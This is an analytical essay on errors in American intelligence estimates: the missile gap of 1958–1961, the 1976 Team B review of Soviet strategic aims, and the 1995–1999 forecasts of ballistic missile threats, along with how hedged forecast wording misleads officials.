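The best clue to the progress of the Soviet ICBM program was its small number of tests. By the summer of 1958 the CIA had detected only six launches. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the Atlas missile, heard from Air Force contacts that the real number was much higher and that CIA staff were hiding it from Dulles. He told Senator Stuart Symington, a Democrat and former Air Force secretary with presidential ambitions, who took the charge to Dulles. A committee under an Air Force colonel found nothing to support the charge. Lanphier's sources had probably counted tests of shorter-range missiles.

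Lanphier then argued that the test count and the estimate could not both be right. Convair had found that a missile needed at least twenty tests before anyone could rely on it, so if the Soviets had made only six, they could not have 100 missiles ready by 1959 or 1960. He thought the test count was wrong, but over the following months Dulles and his staff reluctantly concluded that the error was in the estimate.

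Analysts were slow to lower their estimates of Soviet missiles partly because it is hard to say how long to wait for something before deciding that it isn't going to happen. An outside panel advising Dulles had expected 20 to 30 more Soviet tests between November 1958 and July 1959. By late August there had been 15, and the panel decided that the Soviet pace was "deliberate". Roland Inlow, who ran the CIA's missile branch, estimated from American experience that a force of 500 missiles might require up to 500,000 construction workers, but nobody could find any sign of them.

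In the spring of 1960 analysts checked about 95 suspected launch locations, including those on a list the Air Force had been reluctant to share. The only site they could confirm was the test range at Tyuratam. The Army's intelligence chief correctly argued in a footnote to the August estimate that such negative evidence was significant and that rejecting it led to "unrealistic over-estimation". He had better evidence than the agencies that disagreed with him.

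Those agencies had one good counterargument, that the U-2 had photographed only part of the country. Eisenhower had stopped the flights for sixteen months in the middle of the controversy because he feared provoking the Soviets, and they ended for good on May 1, 1960, when the Soviets shot down Francis Gary Powers. But Generals James Walsh and George Keegan of SAC intelligence went much further, arguing that the Soviets were hiding missiles in barn silos and medieval monasteries. They could then attribute any photograph without missiles to better camouflage, so it is hard to see what evidence would have changed their minds.

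### Services, leaks and the 1960 election

The services' estimates followed their budget interests. A larger Soviet missile force would give SAC more targets and require more American bombers and missiles to replace those destroyed in an attack, so the Air Force gained from high estimates. The Army and Navy competed with it for money and gained from low ones. In the August 1960 estimate, the Air Force projected 700 Soviet launchers by mid-1963, the CIA 400, and the Army and Navy 200.

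Other officials discounted the Army and Navy figures for this reason. The Navy had a further credibility problem because its intelligence chief had refused for years to believe that the Soviets had tested an atomic bomb. But the Army and Navy figures were the closest to the truth, and they were the only ones that would have changed policy. The Air Force's numbers implied that SAC's bases would be in danger by mid-1961, and the CIA's implied danger by the end of that year. The Army and Navy's implied that the bases would be fairly safe. Other agencies could reasonably suspect the motive behind these figures, but they should have taken the Army's argument about the missing evidence more seriously.

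The State Department is the main exception to the pattern. It had no missiles to buy, and Nye observed that its diplomats usually lean toward optimism. Yet in 1960 its intelligence office sided with the higher estimates, taking a position between the CIA's and the Air Force's.

Outside the agencies, people mostly heard the Air Force's side. Symington and other Democrats took their figures from the Air Force. RAND, the Air Force's research institute, stopped receiving the joint estimates after 1958, when the CIA cut off contractors. Its analysts knew to test their conclusions against lower numbers, so they tried 150 and 250 Soviet missiles. They believed these figures were low enough because they did not know that some agencies were predicting 50.

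John F. Kennedy used the missile gap against the Republicans in the 1960 presidential campaign. Day refutes the claim that Kennedy lacked access to the intelligence in *Of myths and missiles*. Dulles briefed him for more than two hours on July 23, including on Soviet missiles. When Kennedy asked how the United States stood in the missile race, Dulles told him to ask the Defense Department. Dulles's estimates covered only foreign forces, so Kennedy learned about Soviet missiles but not how they compared with American ones. In October Kennedy told a television audience that the Soviets would be ahead in missiles in the early 1960s.

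Thielmann faults Kennedy for misdescribing the trend, and the CIA's forecasts had been falling since 1957. But Kennedy had grounds for claiming a gap, because the CIA was still projecting 150 Soviet launchers for mid-1961, more than twice the number of Atlas missiles in the American plan of 1957. In 1963, as president, he asked for a study of how the mistake had happened.

Eisenhower had more reason to be skeptical. In 1958 he had his staff secretary, Andrew Goodpaster, find out what had become of the bomber gap. Goodpaster found the imaginary second factory and the wrong production rates in the old estimates. Eisenhower also knew about the U-2 and about a radar in Turkey that tracked Soviet tests. He told Symington that the senator's Air Force sources could not know everything, but he would not reveal either secret. Because he kept both secret, he could not show the public why he was calm.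 The U-2 photographs would not have proved his case anyway, because they left large areas uncovered.

### What the satellites showed

The proof came from Corona, a CIA satellite that took photographs from orbit and dropped the film back to Earth. It succeeded in August 1960, after more than a dozen attempts, and that one mission returned more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all the U-2 flights combined. The resolution was much worse, but coverage mattered more than detail for determining whether there were hundreds of launch sites. A December mission photographed an ICBM site at Plesetsk in northern Russia.

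Two other sources helped explain why there were so few sites. In October 1960 a missile exploded on its pad at Tyuratam, killing the commander of the Soviet rocket forces and many others. Analysts gradually worked out that the missile was a new type, which suggested the Soviets might be skipping the SS-6. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence who was spying for the CIA and Britain, told his handlers that the missile gap was a hoax.

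In June 1961 the agencies estimated that the Soviets had 50 to 100 launchers, but wrote that they could not tell whether they had seen so few because their coverage was poor or because few existed. New Corona pictures that summer showed two more complexes and revealed that many suspected areas were empty. *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), issued on September 21, put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers. By then the agencies had good coverage of more than half of the territory where launch sites were most likely. The low figure assumed that the Soviets could fire from only a few launchers, and the high figure allowed for complexes that nobody had found.

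Accounts often give this estimate as exactly four missiles. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* does so, following the memoir of Daniel Ellsberg, who worked at RAND. The declassified text gives a range, and later analysis established the figure of four. The agencies' estimate was too high even after they had cut it drastically.

The analysts' forecast for mid-1963, however, was 75 to 125 launchers, and the Soviets turned out to have 91. Analysts had estimated how many complexes were under construction, allowed for some they had missed, and worked out how long each would take to finish, instead of reasoning from factory capacity. The Air Force dissented again and forecast 250.

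Ellsberg thought the small number also changed what Americans should believe about Soviet aims. The years from 1959 to 1962 were the Soviets' only chance to build a force that could disarm the United States in a surprise attack, and they had not tried. RAND's work had assumed the Soviets were bent on world conquest, as Hitler had been.

### Did the gap build American missiles?

Belfield argues that fear of the gap brought forward the development and stockpiling of ICBMs by about five years. The timing makes the claim about development doubtful. The United States was test-flying an ICBM in June 1957, before the Soviets announced theirs, and had its first Atlas on duty in September 1959, a few months before the first Soviet ICBM.

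The gap probably had more effect on the pace and scale of what followed. Bird and Bird write that the Soviet launches of 1957 led the United States to start or speed up about a dozen strategic weapons programs at once. SAC's commander, General Thomas Power, pressed for about 10,000 Minuteman missiles, the successor to Atlas. Gresham, a military writer, puts that at ten times the number eventually built. By the autumn of 1961 the United States had about forty ICBMs. Officials had the corrected estimate when they settled the weapons budgets for 1962 and 1963, so the mistake alone cannot explain the roughly 1,000 Minutemen the country went on to build.

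### Prudence or bias?

According to Garthoff, the estimators justified high numbers at the time by reasoning that an underestimate might lead to disaster, while an overestimate would only lead the country to buy more defense than it needed. Because they had few photographs and no well-placed spies, many of them thought it prudent to lean toward the worst plausible case.

The best explanation for the missile gap estimates is that poor evidence made all of them too high and each agency's interests decided how high. The Army and Navy wanted low numbers, yet in August 1960 they still forecast more than ten times as many Soviet ICBMs as there were the following summer. The State Department had no money at stake, and its forecast was even further off. But caution doesn't explain why the agencies disagreed as they did. From the spring of 1960 they worked from largely the same evidence, and the Air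 Force, which stood to gain most from a large Soviet force, kept forecasting the largest one. In September 1961, satellite pictures persuaded every other agency that the force was small.

The insurance argument also has a weakness. It was up to the president to decide whether to prepare for the most likely threat or the most dangerous one, but Garthoff says that nobody put the question to policymakers directly. The estimators partly decided it for them by building caution into the numbers, when they could have given a most likely figure and a worst case, each clearly labeled. Garthoff adds that overinsuring does harm, because the rival reacts to the weapons bought as insurance. The Soviets paused at 209 ICBM launchers between 1963 and 1965, then built up to about 1,450 by 1971. That does not prove that they were responding to the American lead, but the buildup was larger than American analysts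 expected. CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* reports that these analysts failed to recognize in their 1960s forecasts how much Moscow would sacrifice to match American missiles.

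## Team B and the Soviet estimates of 1976

After overestimating Soviet missiles in the late 1950s, American intelligence agencies spent most of the 1960s underestimating them. By the mid-1970s, critics wanted outsiders to look at the evidence. In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then Director of Central Intelligence, let three panels of outsiders study the same secret material as the analysts writing that year's estimate of Soviet strategic forces. The analysts became known as Team A and the outsiders as Team B. Most people who mention Team B mean only the panel on Soviet objectives, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes. It concluded that the Soviet Union wanted to be able to fight and win a nuclear war, and most of its specific forecasts were wrong.

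### Why outsiders wanted a rival team

In 1974 the nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter published evidence that the agencies had persistently underestimated the Soviet threat, although the public remembered them for exaggerating it. As Pipes (1986), in *Team B*, his defense of the exercise, recalls, this helped to make the agencies' overseers uneasy. The record of the 1960s supports Wohlstetter. Garthoff compares the forecasts of Soviet ICBM launchers with what the Soviets deployed:

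| Estimate | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| October 1963 | 400–700 by mid-1969 | 858 |
| October 1964 | 400–700 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | 500–1,000 by mid-1975 | 1,601 |
| October 1966 | 800–1,200 by mid-1976 | 1,601 |

Even the Air Force forecast only 600 to 900 missile launchers in its 1964 dissent. The analysts had assumed that the Soviets would stop building once they had enough missiles to deter an attack. According to a CIA history, these errors were about as large as those of the missile gap in number of launchers, but much smaller as a share of the Soviet force.

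Wohlstetter was right that the estimates of the 1960s had understated Soviet strategic forces, but by the time anyone acted on his criticism, the estimates had begun to overstate them. A 1989 CIA review found that every annual estimate from 1974 to 1986 had overstated how fast the Soviets were modernizing those forces.

The dispute was also about détente, the policy of easing tensions with Moscow that President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger pursued. In 1972 the two countries agreed in the SALT I talks to cap their missile launchers. The policy was easier to defend if the Soviets would settle for parity. Pipes claims that the White House therefore disliked estimates that stressed the Soviet threat, and pressed the agencies to write only about hardware. But in the two interventions from 1969 that Garthoff documents, officials wanted the estimates to be more alarming. Kissinger asked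 the CIA to reconsider its correct judgment that a new version of a Soviet missile did not carry several separately aimed warheads. The Defense Secretary's office objected to a passage in which analysts doubted that the Soviets could ever attack without suffering unacceptable retaliation, and the CIA's director deleted it.

In August 1975 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of business executives, retired officers and public figures, asked President Ford for a "competitive analysis". William Colby, Bush's predecessor, resisted and offered instead an internal review of the CIA's past estimates. According to the board's executive secretary, the review was so damning that Bush could hardly refuse the board's proposal. Bush had agreed to it by June 1976.

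### How the exercise worked

One Team B panel studied Soviet air defenses, another the accuracy of Soviet missiles, and the third Soviet strategic objectives. Team A was the group of analysts from several agencies who were already drafting the 1976 estimate, which covered far more than the panels' three questions. Its members disagreed among themselves, and more of them came from the Defense Department than from the CIA.

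Accounts differ on who chose the outsiders. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978), members of the advisory board took an active role. Pipes says the CIA ran the search and approached two other people before him. He then took two names from a CIA list and proposed nine more, of which the agency accepted seven. They included Paul Nitze, a former deputy defense secretary, and Daniel Graham, who had just retired as head of the Defense Intelligence Agency.

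According to the panel's own report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (CIA, 1976), its members were chosen from experts known to take "a more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. Its task was also one-sided. When Pipes asked whether the panel should judge between competing views or argue for one, CIA officials told him to make the strongest case he could if he disagreed with the official estimate.

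The panel received the same data as Team A and whatever else it requested, though members had to read the most sensitive material at CIA headquarters. It had twelve weeks, which it admitted was not enough. Its briefers included Sherman Kent and General George Keegan, then head of Air Force intelligence, who had argued during the missile gap that the Soviets were hiding missiles in monasteries.

The Senate committee later complained that the panel had spent much of its time criticizing old estimates when it was supposed to write alternatives to parts of the new one. Pipes replied that nobody had restricted the panel's scope. A CIA memorandum, *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976), complicates that claim because it records that Pipes handed out a letter from the advisory board stating the purpose of the exercise. His better argument was that the panel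 would soon dissolve, and an alternative estimate would do little good if the CIA then went back to the methods that had produced the errors.

The two sides exchanged drafts in late October, and Pipes's panel met Team A at CIA headquarters on November 5. The CIA sent young analysts, some barely out of graduate school, to argue with generals, senior officials and professors. Pipes recalls that one analyst could not speak after a hostile question. The committee blamed the agency for the mismatch, which also made the meeting a poor test of which side had the better evidence.

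The Boston Globe reported on the panel's work on October 20, and the New York Times put the story on its front page on December 26, less than a month before Jimmy Carter took office with a promise to pursue arms control and cut defense spending. According to Pipes, Bush had spoken to the Times reporter. Pipes then gave the reporter an interview as well. The committee could not determine who first leaked the story, but it found that a widely reported claim, that Team B had turned the official estimate "around 180 degrees", was false.

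### The argument over missile accuracy

A warhead has to land close to a hardened silo to destroy the missile inside. Analysts measure accuracy by circular error probable, the radius of the circle around the target within which half the warheads will land. When the Soviets began deploying a new generation of missiles in 1974, American agencies put this figure at about 470 meters at best. Team B thought the missiles were more accurate, and after 1976 the official estimates generally used about 400 meters.

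The committee found the discussions on air defense and missile accuracy the most rewarding part of the exercise, with give-and-take between the teams. But the revised accuracy figure was further from the truth than the old one. In *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, Podvig (2008) used the papers of a senior Soviet defense official to show that the missiles' actual error was 650 to 700 meters. Both teams had exaggerated the threat from the missiles, the outsiders more so.

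The mistake grew when the Soviets tested improved versions of their missiles in late 1977. American agencies estimated their accuracy at 220 to 280 meters, but according to Soviet records it was 350 to 430. Garthoff attributes this error to the agencies' reading of the tests, not to Team B. In 1981 the agencies judged that Soviet missiles could destroy 75 to 80 percent of the silos holding America's Minuteman missiles. Politicians warned of a "window of vulnerability", and the fear helped justify new American missiles and, eventually, the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile defense program. Podvig calculates that the Soviets barely reached the feared capability in 1991.

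The agencies could eventually correct the mistake because missile accuracy, unlike Soviet intentions, can be measured. In 1985 they revised their accuracy estimate for one of the improved missiles from about 220 meters to about 390, which is within the range in the Soviet records.

### Mirror imaging, worked through

Pipes's panel thought that mirror imaging was probably the most serious cause of the agencies' errors. According to the panel, analysts started from the American view that nuclear war would be mutual suicide, so the only rational use for nuclear weapons was to deter others from using theirs. They assumed that Soviet leaders shared this view and would therefore build enough missiles for deterrence, stop at parity, and prefer to spend the money on civilians. When the Soviets kept building, analysts attributed it to a Soviet fear of invasion rather than a wish for superiority.

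Pipes later explained the mistake as asking the wrong question about a rival. An analyst can ask what he would be doing if he behaved as the rival does, or what people with the rival's history and beliefs are likely to want. The first question is easier but often gives the wrong answer. The panel thought the answer to the second lay in Soviet military writings, which treated nuclear war as winnable and nuclear weapons as one of many tools for political ends.

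The panel had a good documentary example in the 1969 estimate, where the agencies moved Soviet medium bombers and medium-range missiles, which mainly threatened Europe and China, into a separate section. A year later the agencies dropped these weapons from that series of estimates. The drafters had explained that their method was "basically the same as that being used by DoD", the US Department of Defense. But the Soviet Union bordered its rivals, and its planners did not necessarily divide their weapons as Americans did. The Senate committee partly agreed with the panel, finding that the 1976 estimate's discussion of Soviet objectives was too brief to be useful.

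Mirror imaging does not fully explain the low forecasts of the 1960s, however. Garthoff points out that the United States also said it wanted only to deter, yet it had built more than 1,000 ICBMs and a large submarine force. Analysts would have come much closer to the right number if they had expected the Soviets to copy what the Americans had done. They mistakenly assumed that the Soviets would follow the American theory of deterrence, which the Americans had not strictly followed themselves.

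Pipes's panel also reasoned from American behavior when it helped its case. Analysts disagreed about whether the Soviet Backfire bomber was meant to attack the United States or only targets nearer home. The panel argued that the bomber's short range did not rule out attacks on the United States, since the United States planned to refuel its own short-range FB-111 in flight to attack the Soviet Union. The comparison shows that the Soviets could have used the Backfire this way, but not that they planned to.

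Evidence that Soviet leaders did not think like Americans does not establish what they believed. Team B inferred from doctrine and the size of the buildup that they wanted to win a nuclear war. Podvig found other explanations in the Soviet records. After a fierce internal debate around 1970, Soviet leaders decided to put missiles with several warheads in hardened silos, so that enough would survive an American attack to strike back. They approved three such missiles at once, largely to satisfy rival design bureaus and limit the cost of converting silos. They also decided against deploying guided warheads that would have made their missiles far more accurate, an odd choice for a country planning to strike first. Senior Soviet officers interviewed in the early 1990s likewise denied that they had sought a first-strike capability. Garthoff thinks what Soviet leaders believed cannot be fully determined,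 but no evidence has emerged that they ever thought they could win.

### Missing evidence and failed forecasts

The panel's treatment of submarines shows how hard its view was to disprove. American missile submarines were difficult to find at sea, and in 1975 the agencies gave the Soviets little chance of detecting and tracking them in the open ocean within ten years. The panel noted that the Soviets had been spending heavily on detection methods that did not depend on sound. It wrote that "the absence of a deployed system by this time is difficult to understand," and suggested that the Soviets might already have secretly deployed one.

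The simpler explanation was that the research had not succeeded. The panel did have a point, because ten years is a long time to firmly rule out technologies that American experts poorly understood. It asked for a neutral scientific review and said only that the chance of Soviet success was "not zero". That was surely true, but it gave officials little help in deciding how worried to be, since 1 percent and 40 percent are both above zero.

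Pipes reasoned in a similar way ten years later. Howard Stoertz, who had led Team A, wrote to the magazine Commentary that Soviet behavior since 1977 cast doubt on Pipes's view that Moscow thought it could win a nuclear war. Pipes answered that the Soviets had toned down their boasts about winning such a war largely because the publicity around Team B had shown them how much these damaged their image. He thus treated Soviet boasts as evidence for his view but did not count their decline as evidence against it.

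The panel's more concrete judgments can be checked against what happened:

| Subject | The panel's view in 1976 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Backfire bomber | perhaps 500 built by early 1984 | 235 |
| SS-16 mobile ICBM | program would "continue apace" | never deployed |
| SS-20 medium-range missile | could easily be converted into an ICBM | none converted |
| Mobile missile defense | the Soviets would field a system | none fielded |
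| Submarine detection | a new system might already be in use | none appeared |
| Economic limits on strategic forces | none visible, and unlikely soon | growth in military spending had already slowed |

CIA analysts found in 1982 that Soviet military spending had grown by only about 2 percent a year since 1976, and that spending on weapons had hardly grown at all. The agencies on Team A's side had believed the rate was 4 to 5 percent, so they were wrong about this too.

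Team B's SS-16 forecast was more reasonable than the outcome suggests. Podvig reports that in the mid-1970s the Soviets planned to deploy about 260 of these missiles by 1985, but they were dissatisfied with the missile and agreed to give it up in arms control talks. Garthoff concludes, however, that virtually all of Team B's criticisms of the official estimate proved wrong, and that its specific corrections always made the threat look larger. One would expect such consistent errors from a panel whose members had all been chosen for their somber views.

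### The verdicts

In its 1978 review, the Senate committee approved of having outside experts review estimates, but objected to how the panel on objectives had been assembled, which it thought had predetermined the result. It declined to judge which team was right about the Soviet Union. Senator Malcolm Wallop protested that nobody can assess the quality of an estimate without asking whether it is accurate. He was right in principle, but most of the forecasts could not yet be checked in 1978. When they could be, the panel he was defending did poorly.

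Senator Gary Hart called the exercise camouflage for a political effort to make the estimates bleaker. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan saw nothing wrong with a one-sided panel, because its purpose was to find out why earlier estimates had been misleading, and so it made sense to choose people who disagreed with them. He suggested that a similar team in 1962 might have consisted of people who had doubted the missile gap.

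Pipes also disputed the committee's impartiality. Harold Ford, who had recently retired from the CIA, drafted its report, and according to Pipes an early version accused the panel of conspiring with the advisory board. The committee revised the text after Pipes and others protested. In an internal CIA memorandum, *SSCI Statement on A/B Team* (1978), an official described the final version as "a dead horse which has shown no improvement with age."

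*Killing Détente: The Right Attacks the CIA* (1998), by Anne Cahn, is the most detailed critical history of the exercise. Garthoff, who recommends the book, adds that some members of the advisory board were then helping to organize the Committee on the Present Danger, which campaigned against détente and the SALT talks. Nitze was one of its founders, and Pipes joined its executive committee in 1977. Pipes objected that critics attacked the panel's motives instead of asking whether it was right. Motives don't make a claim false, but most people could not read the classified evidence and had to decide how far to trust the panel, so it was fair to consider how its members had been chosen.

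Pipes believed that the panel had forced Team A to revise its estimate drastically. Stoertz replied that the agencies had been growing more concerned for years as evidence of new Soviet programs accumulated, and that they had adopted only some of the outsiders' points. Garthoff, writing after most of the documents had been declassified, largely agrees with Stoertz. The CIA became a little more cautious in its statements about Soviet aims, and the military agencies felt encouraged. In the 1976 estimate, the Air Force dissented in terms much like Team B's and the State Department dissented in the opposite direction, so the president could have found both the alarming view and a rebuttal there.

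Team B may have had more influence on politics than on the estimates. According to Pipes, nearly thirty members of the Committee on the Present Danger received high posts in the first weeks of the Reagan administration. *Team B*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, examines whether the outsiders contributed to the military buildup of the 1980s. They probably helped make the case for it, but Pipes thought they had mostly put into words what many officials and experts already suspected. Even without them, the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 would have strengthened support for higher spending.

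The panel still has defenders. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) credits it with exposing mirror imaging and other habits that continue to distort American assessments. Analysts can accept that criticism without accepting the panel's view of the Soviet Union.

### Which parts of the design failed

Giving the outside panels full access to the evidence worked. They found real weaknesses, and Stoertz partly credited them for later estimates that paid more attention to Soviet doctrine. Narrow technical questions also led to a useful exchange, although the experts on the accuracy panel argued constructively and still moved an estimate away from the truth.

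Moynihan's defense of the one-sided panel is partly right. Committed critics are good at finding the strongest case against an estimate, but they can't show how likely that case is to be true. To judge that, Bush needed people without a stake in either view to weigh the arguments, and probably another panel arguing that the threat was overstated. Garthoff thinks a more imaginative "Team C" was needed in 1976. Pipes's panel warned that within ten years the Soviets might expect to have enough superiority to challenge vital Western interests directly. Ten years later Mikhail Gorbachev was making concessions to end the arms race, and no team had been asked to consider whether the Soviet Union might weaken.

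The two teams also answered different questions. Team A described and forecast the full range of Soviet forces, while Pipes's panel wrote about Soviet aims and the agencies' past mistakes. If both had been required to state probabilities for the same events, such as more than 400 Backfires by 1984, later officials could have compared their accuracy. A stricter organizer could have prevented both the leaks and the mismatched debate. Congress also turned to outsiders for the commission on missile threats that reported in 1998.

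## Forecasts of long-range missiles, 1995–1999

In November 1995, American intelligence agencies judged that no new country would be able to hit the contiguous United States with a ballistic missile for at least fifteen years. Less than three years later, a commission set up by Congress warned that North Korea and Iran could each do so within about five years of deciding to. The agencies had forecast what would happen by 2010, while the commission had estimated how long a program would take once it started. In the debate over national missile defense, however, the two judgments sounded like rival forecasts of the same date.

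### The 1995 estimate

The National Intelligence Council's *Emerging Missile Threats to North America During the Next 15 Years* (NIE 95-19, 1995) reviewed 18 countries and stated that none "will develop or otherwise acquire" a missile able to reach the 48 contiguous states or Canada. The Pentagon's missile defense office and Space Command had both requested the estimate. Among the hostile countries, North Korea had the most advanced program. Its Taepo Dong 2, then in development, might reach parts of Alaska and the far western end of the Hawaiian chain, which the main judgment did not cover.

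The analysts were less certain in the body of the estimate, where they called the likelihood of any Third World country developing an ICBM by 2010 "low". They also said North Korea might have one as early as 2010, but only if its program was more aggressive than they thought likely and moved faster than they thought possible.

The analysts judged that India, Israel and Japan could each build an ICBM in as few as five years if they wanted one, but that none would make the investment. The estimate therefore already contained both kinds of claim that people would later argue over, how soon a country could build a missile and whether it would choose to.

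The 15-year horizon was a compromise. John McLaughlin, the council's vice chairman, told the Senate Intelligence Committee in December 1996 that 20 years had seemed too speculative, while five or ten would have been of little use to the people who buy weapons (*Intelligence Analysis of the Long Range Missile Threat to the United States*, 1997).

### The attack in Congress and the Gates review

President Clinton and opponents of the Defend America Act, a bill to deploy a missile defense as soon as possible, cited the estimate as a reason to wait, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Flawed Intelligence Report No Guide for Missile Threat*. Supporters of missile defense attacked the estimate. One member of the Senate Intelligence Committee said on the Senate floor that it had been "dramatically influenced by the White House". McLaughlin denied that officials had tried to shape any of its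 judgments and said analysts had moved some dates back by a few years because of new information.

In *Foreign Missile Threats* (1996), Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office compared the 1995 estimate with two from 1993 and found that the wording had changed more than the substance. In 1993 the agencies had called the probability of a new threat to the contiguous states low. In 1995 they worded their main judgment as if it were 100 percent certain, which the auditors thought the agencies' evidence didn't support. The agencies recorded twelve dissents in the 1995 estimate, but none in the key judgments.

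The auditors also objected that the analysts had not identified their critical assumptions. The auditors found several by reading closely, including that no country with ICBMs would sell them and that a new ICBM would need about five years of flight tests. The second assumption was the basis for the agencies' confidence that they would have at least five years' warning.

Congress also ordered an independent review. Robert Gates, a former Director of Central Intelligence, chaired the panel of seven, and its unclassified report is the CIA's *NIE 95-19* (1996). The panel unanimously found no evidence of politicization and called the accusations irresponsible. But it described the estimate as "politically naive", because senior managers had not warned the analysts how people would use it.

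Haste had weakened the estimate further. The terms of reference took months, the original drafter left, and the first draft was unsatisfactory. The analysts then rushed to finish in the fall of 1995, although two internal reviewers warned that the analysis was too thin. Small changes to the title had also narrowed the question. The panel called the failure to consider Alaska and Hawaii more fully "foolish from every possible perspective".

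The panel's best criticism was that the analysts had said little about why a government might want an ICBM, because they thought nobody could build one soon. Cruise missiles launched from ships were already feasible, but the analysts dismissed that threat because they saw no motive for it. Motive also affects how long development takes, since a government that wants a crude weapon to frighten the United States needs much less accuracy than one that wants to hit a military base. The panel recommended a permanent red team to look for routes to a missile threat that the agencies had not expected.

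Yet the panel thought the agencies had a stronger case than they had presented. China had taken more than 20 years to develop one of its ICBMs and India more than 15 to develop a space rocket, both with far greater resources than North Korea. A country that bought parts abroad would still have to do the slow work of making them function together. The panel agreed that a Third World country was unlikely to build its own ICBM before 2010. Its conclusion is more convincing because Gates favored missile defense. He told the senators it was "absurd" that the country could not stop even a single errant missile.

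### The Rumsfeld Commission

The law that ordered the Gates review also created a commission to make a new assessment of the threat. Congressional leaders of both parties nominated its nine members. Donald Rumsfeld, a former defense secretary, chaired it. The other members included R. James Woolsey, a former Director of Central Intelligence who had criticized the 1995 estimate; Paul Wolfowitz, a veteran of Team B; and the physicist Richard Garwin, a longtime critic of missile defense. The members disagreed about how to respond to missile threats, so their unanimous assessment was harder to dismiss than Team B's.

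The Rumsfeld Commission (1998) worked for six months with access to the agencies' most restricted material. The commissioners asked what a program still had to do before a first long-range flight, rather than how far it had come, and whether it could do the remaining work secretly or with foreign help. They looked at inputs, such as technology bought abroad and how urgently a country was building its facilities, because these appear before any missile does. They accepted that this meant extrapolating beyond the hard evidence. They thought the usual approach had produced assessments that lagged two to eight years behind the real programs.

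The Rumsfeld Commission concluded in July 1998 that North Korea and Iran could "inflict major destruction" on the United States within about five years of a decision to acquire the capability, and Iraq within ten. The U.S. government might not know about the decision for several of those years. The commissioners rejected the intelligence agencies' description of foreign assistance as a "wild card" because it was already routine. They also had good reason to doubt the assumption about flight tests, since North Korea had deployed a shorter-range missile, the No Dong, after what was believed to be one successful test.

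The commissioners did not estimate how likely either government was to make the decision, and they explicitly left open whether Iran had already made it. But they also wrote that both countries placed a high priority on threatening American territory and were pursuing the means to do it. Most readers would take this to mean that the five years had begun. The end point was also unclear, because elsewhere the summary counts the five years to a first flight rather than to a usable weapon.

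### From "likely" to "could"

On August 31, 1998, less than seven weeks after the commission reported, North Korea launched a Taepo Dong 1 in a failed attempt to put a small satellite into orbit. The rocket had a third stage that American analysts had not known about. In the unclassified version of the next estimate, the National Intelligence Council's *Foreign Missile Developments and the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States* (1999), the agencies judged that their 1994 forecasts had put the test flights years too early. The forecasts had been about right on when North Korea would show that it could build a rocket of intercontinental range, but wrong about which rocket it would be.

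The agencies now projected that by 2015 the United States would "most likely" face an ICBM threat from North Korea, "probably" from Iran and "possibly" from Iraq. They also listed what each country could do, whether or not they expected it. Robert Walpole, who oversaw the estimate, explained the change at a Senate Governmental Affairs Committee hearing, published as *Ballistic Missile Threats to the United States* (2000). He said that earlier estimates had covered only what was likely, that the Rumsfeld Commission had covered only what was possible, and that an honest analysis needed both. For example, the analysts agreed that Iraq could test an ICBM by 2005 but was not likely to.

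Some analysts objected within the estimate itself that its emphasis on what countries "could" do gave implausible developments too much credence. Walpole recalled that the day after its release, a newspaper quoted an expert who complained that the agencies had covered only what countries could do. When Walpole called him, the expert admitted he had not read the estimate, a kind of carelessness that estimators have to expect.

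At the same time, the agencies also began to date a threat from a missile's first successful flight test instead of its deployment, since a country could make threats with a missile it had tested once. They also began to count threats to any of the 50 states. Cirincione (2000) argued in *Assessing the Assessment* that these changes and the use of "could" explained almost all the difference from the earlier estimates. He estimated that the switch to flight tests brought the date forward by about five years, and that including the far end of Alaska cut the required range by some 5,000 kilometers.

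Cirincione opposed a rushed deployment of missile defenses, and he gave the August launch less weight than it deserved. The two changes were defensible, because Alaska and Hawaii are part of the United States and a single tested missile could affect a crisis. But he was right that a reader who compared the 1995 and 1999 headlines would see a sudden leap in foreign missile programs, when much of the difference came from a change in the definition of a threat.

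### Restating the claims

In a hypothetical example with invented figures, two analysts in 1998 agree about North Korean engineering. Both think that if North Korea starts a full ICBM program by the end of 2005, it has a 60 percent chance of a working missile by the end of 2010. They disagree only about whether it will start the program by then.

| | Analyst A | Analyst B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that North Korea starts by the end of 2005 | 20% | 90% |
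| Chance that it then succeeds by the end of 2010 | 60% | 60% |
| **Chance of a missile by the end of 2010** | **12%** | **54%** |
| Accepts "unlikely within 15 years" of 1995? | yes | no |
| Accepts "within about five years of a decision"? | yes | yes |
| Accepts "could have one by 2010"? | yes | yes |

Analyst A can accept all three statements without contradiction. Both analysts accept the last two, although one thinks a missile by 2010 is more than four times as likely as the other does. The five-year statement concerns only the second row of the table, and "could" rules out little except a probability of zero. To compare the statements, an official would have to convert each into the probability of the same event by the same date, which requires estimating the chance of a decision. The official would also have to specify whether that event is a first test or a deployment, because the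 two can be years apart.

Officials told that a rival could have AGI "within three years of a national effort" could easily remember the three years but forget that they are counted from the start of a national effort.

### What happened

North Korea first tested an ICBM in July 2017, and that November it tested a larger one with the range to reach the whole United States. The main judgment of 1995 was therefore correct, since the period it covered ended in November 2010, more than six years before the first test. The analysts did less well on the Taepo Dong 2. They disagreed over whether it might be operational by 2000 or no earlier than 2005, but North Korea did not test it until 2006, when it failed soon after launch. Although the main judgment was correct, that doesn't show that the agencies were justified in writing as if they were certain. A judgment of "very unlikely" would have been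 just as accurate, and easier to defend when the third stage appeared.

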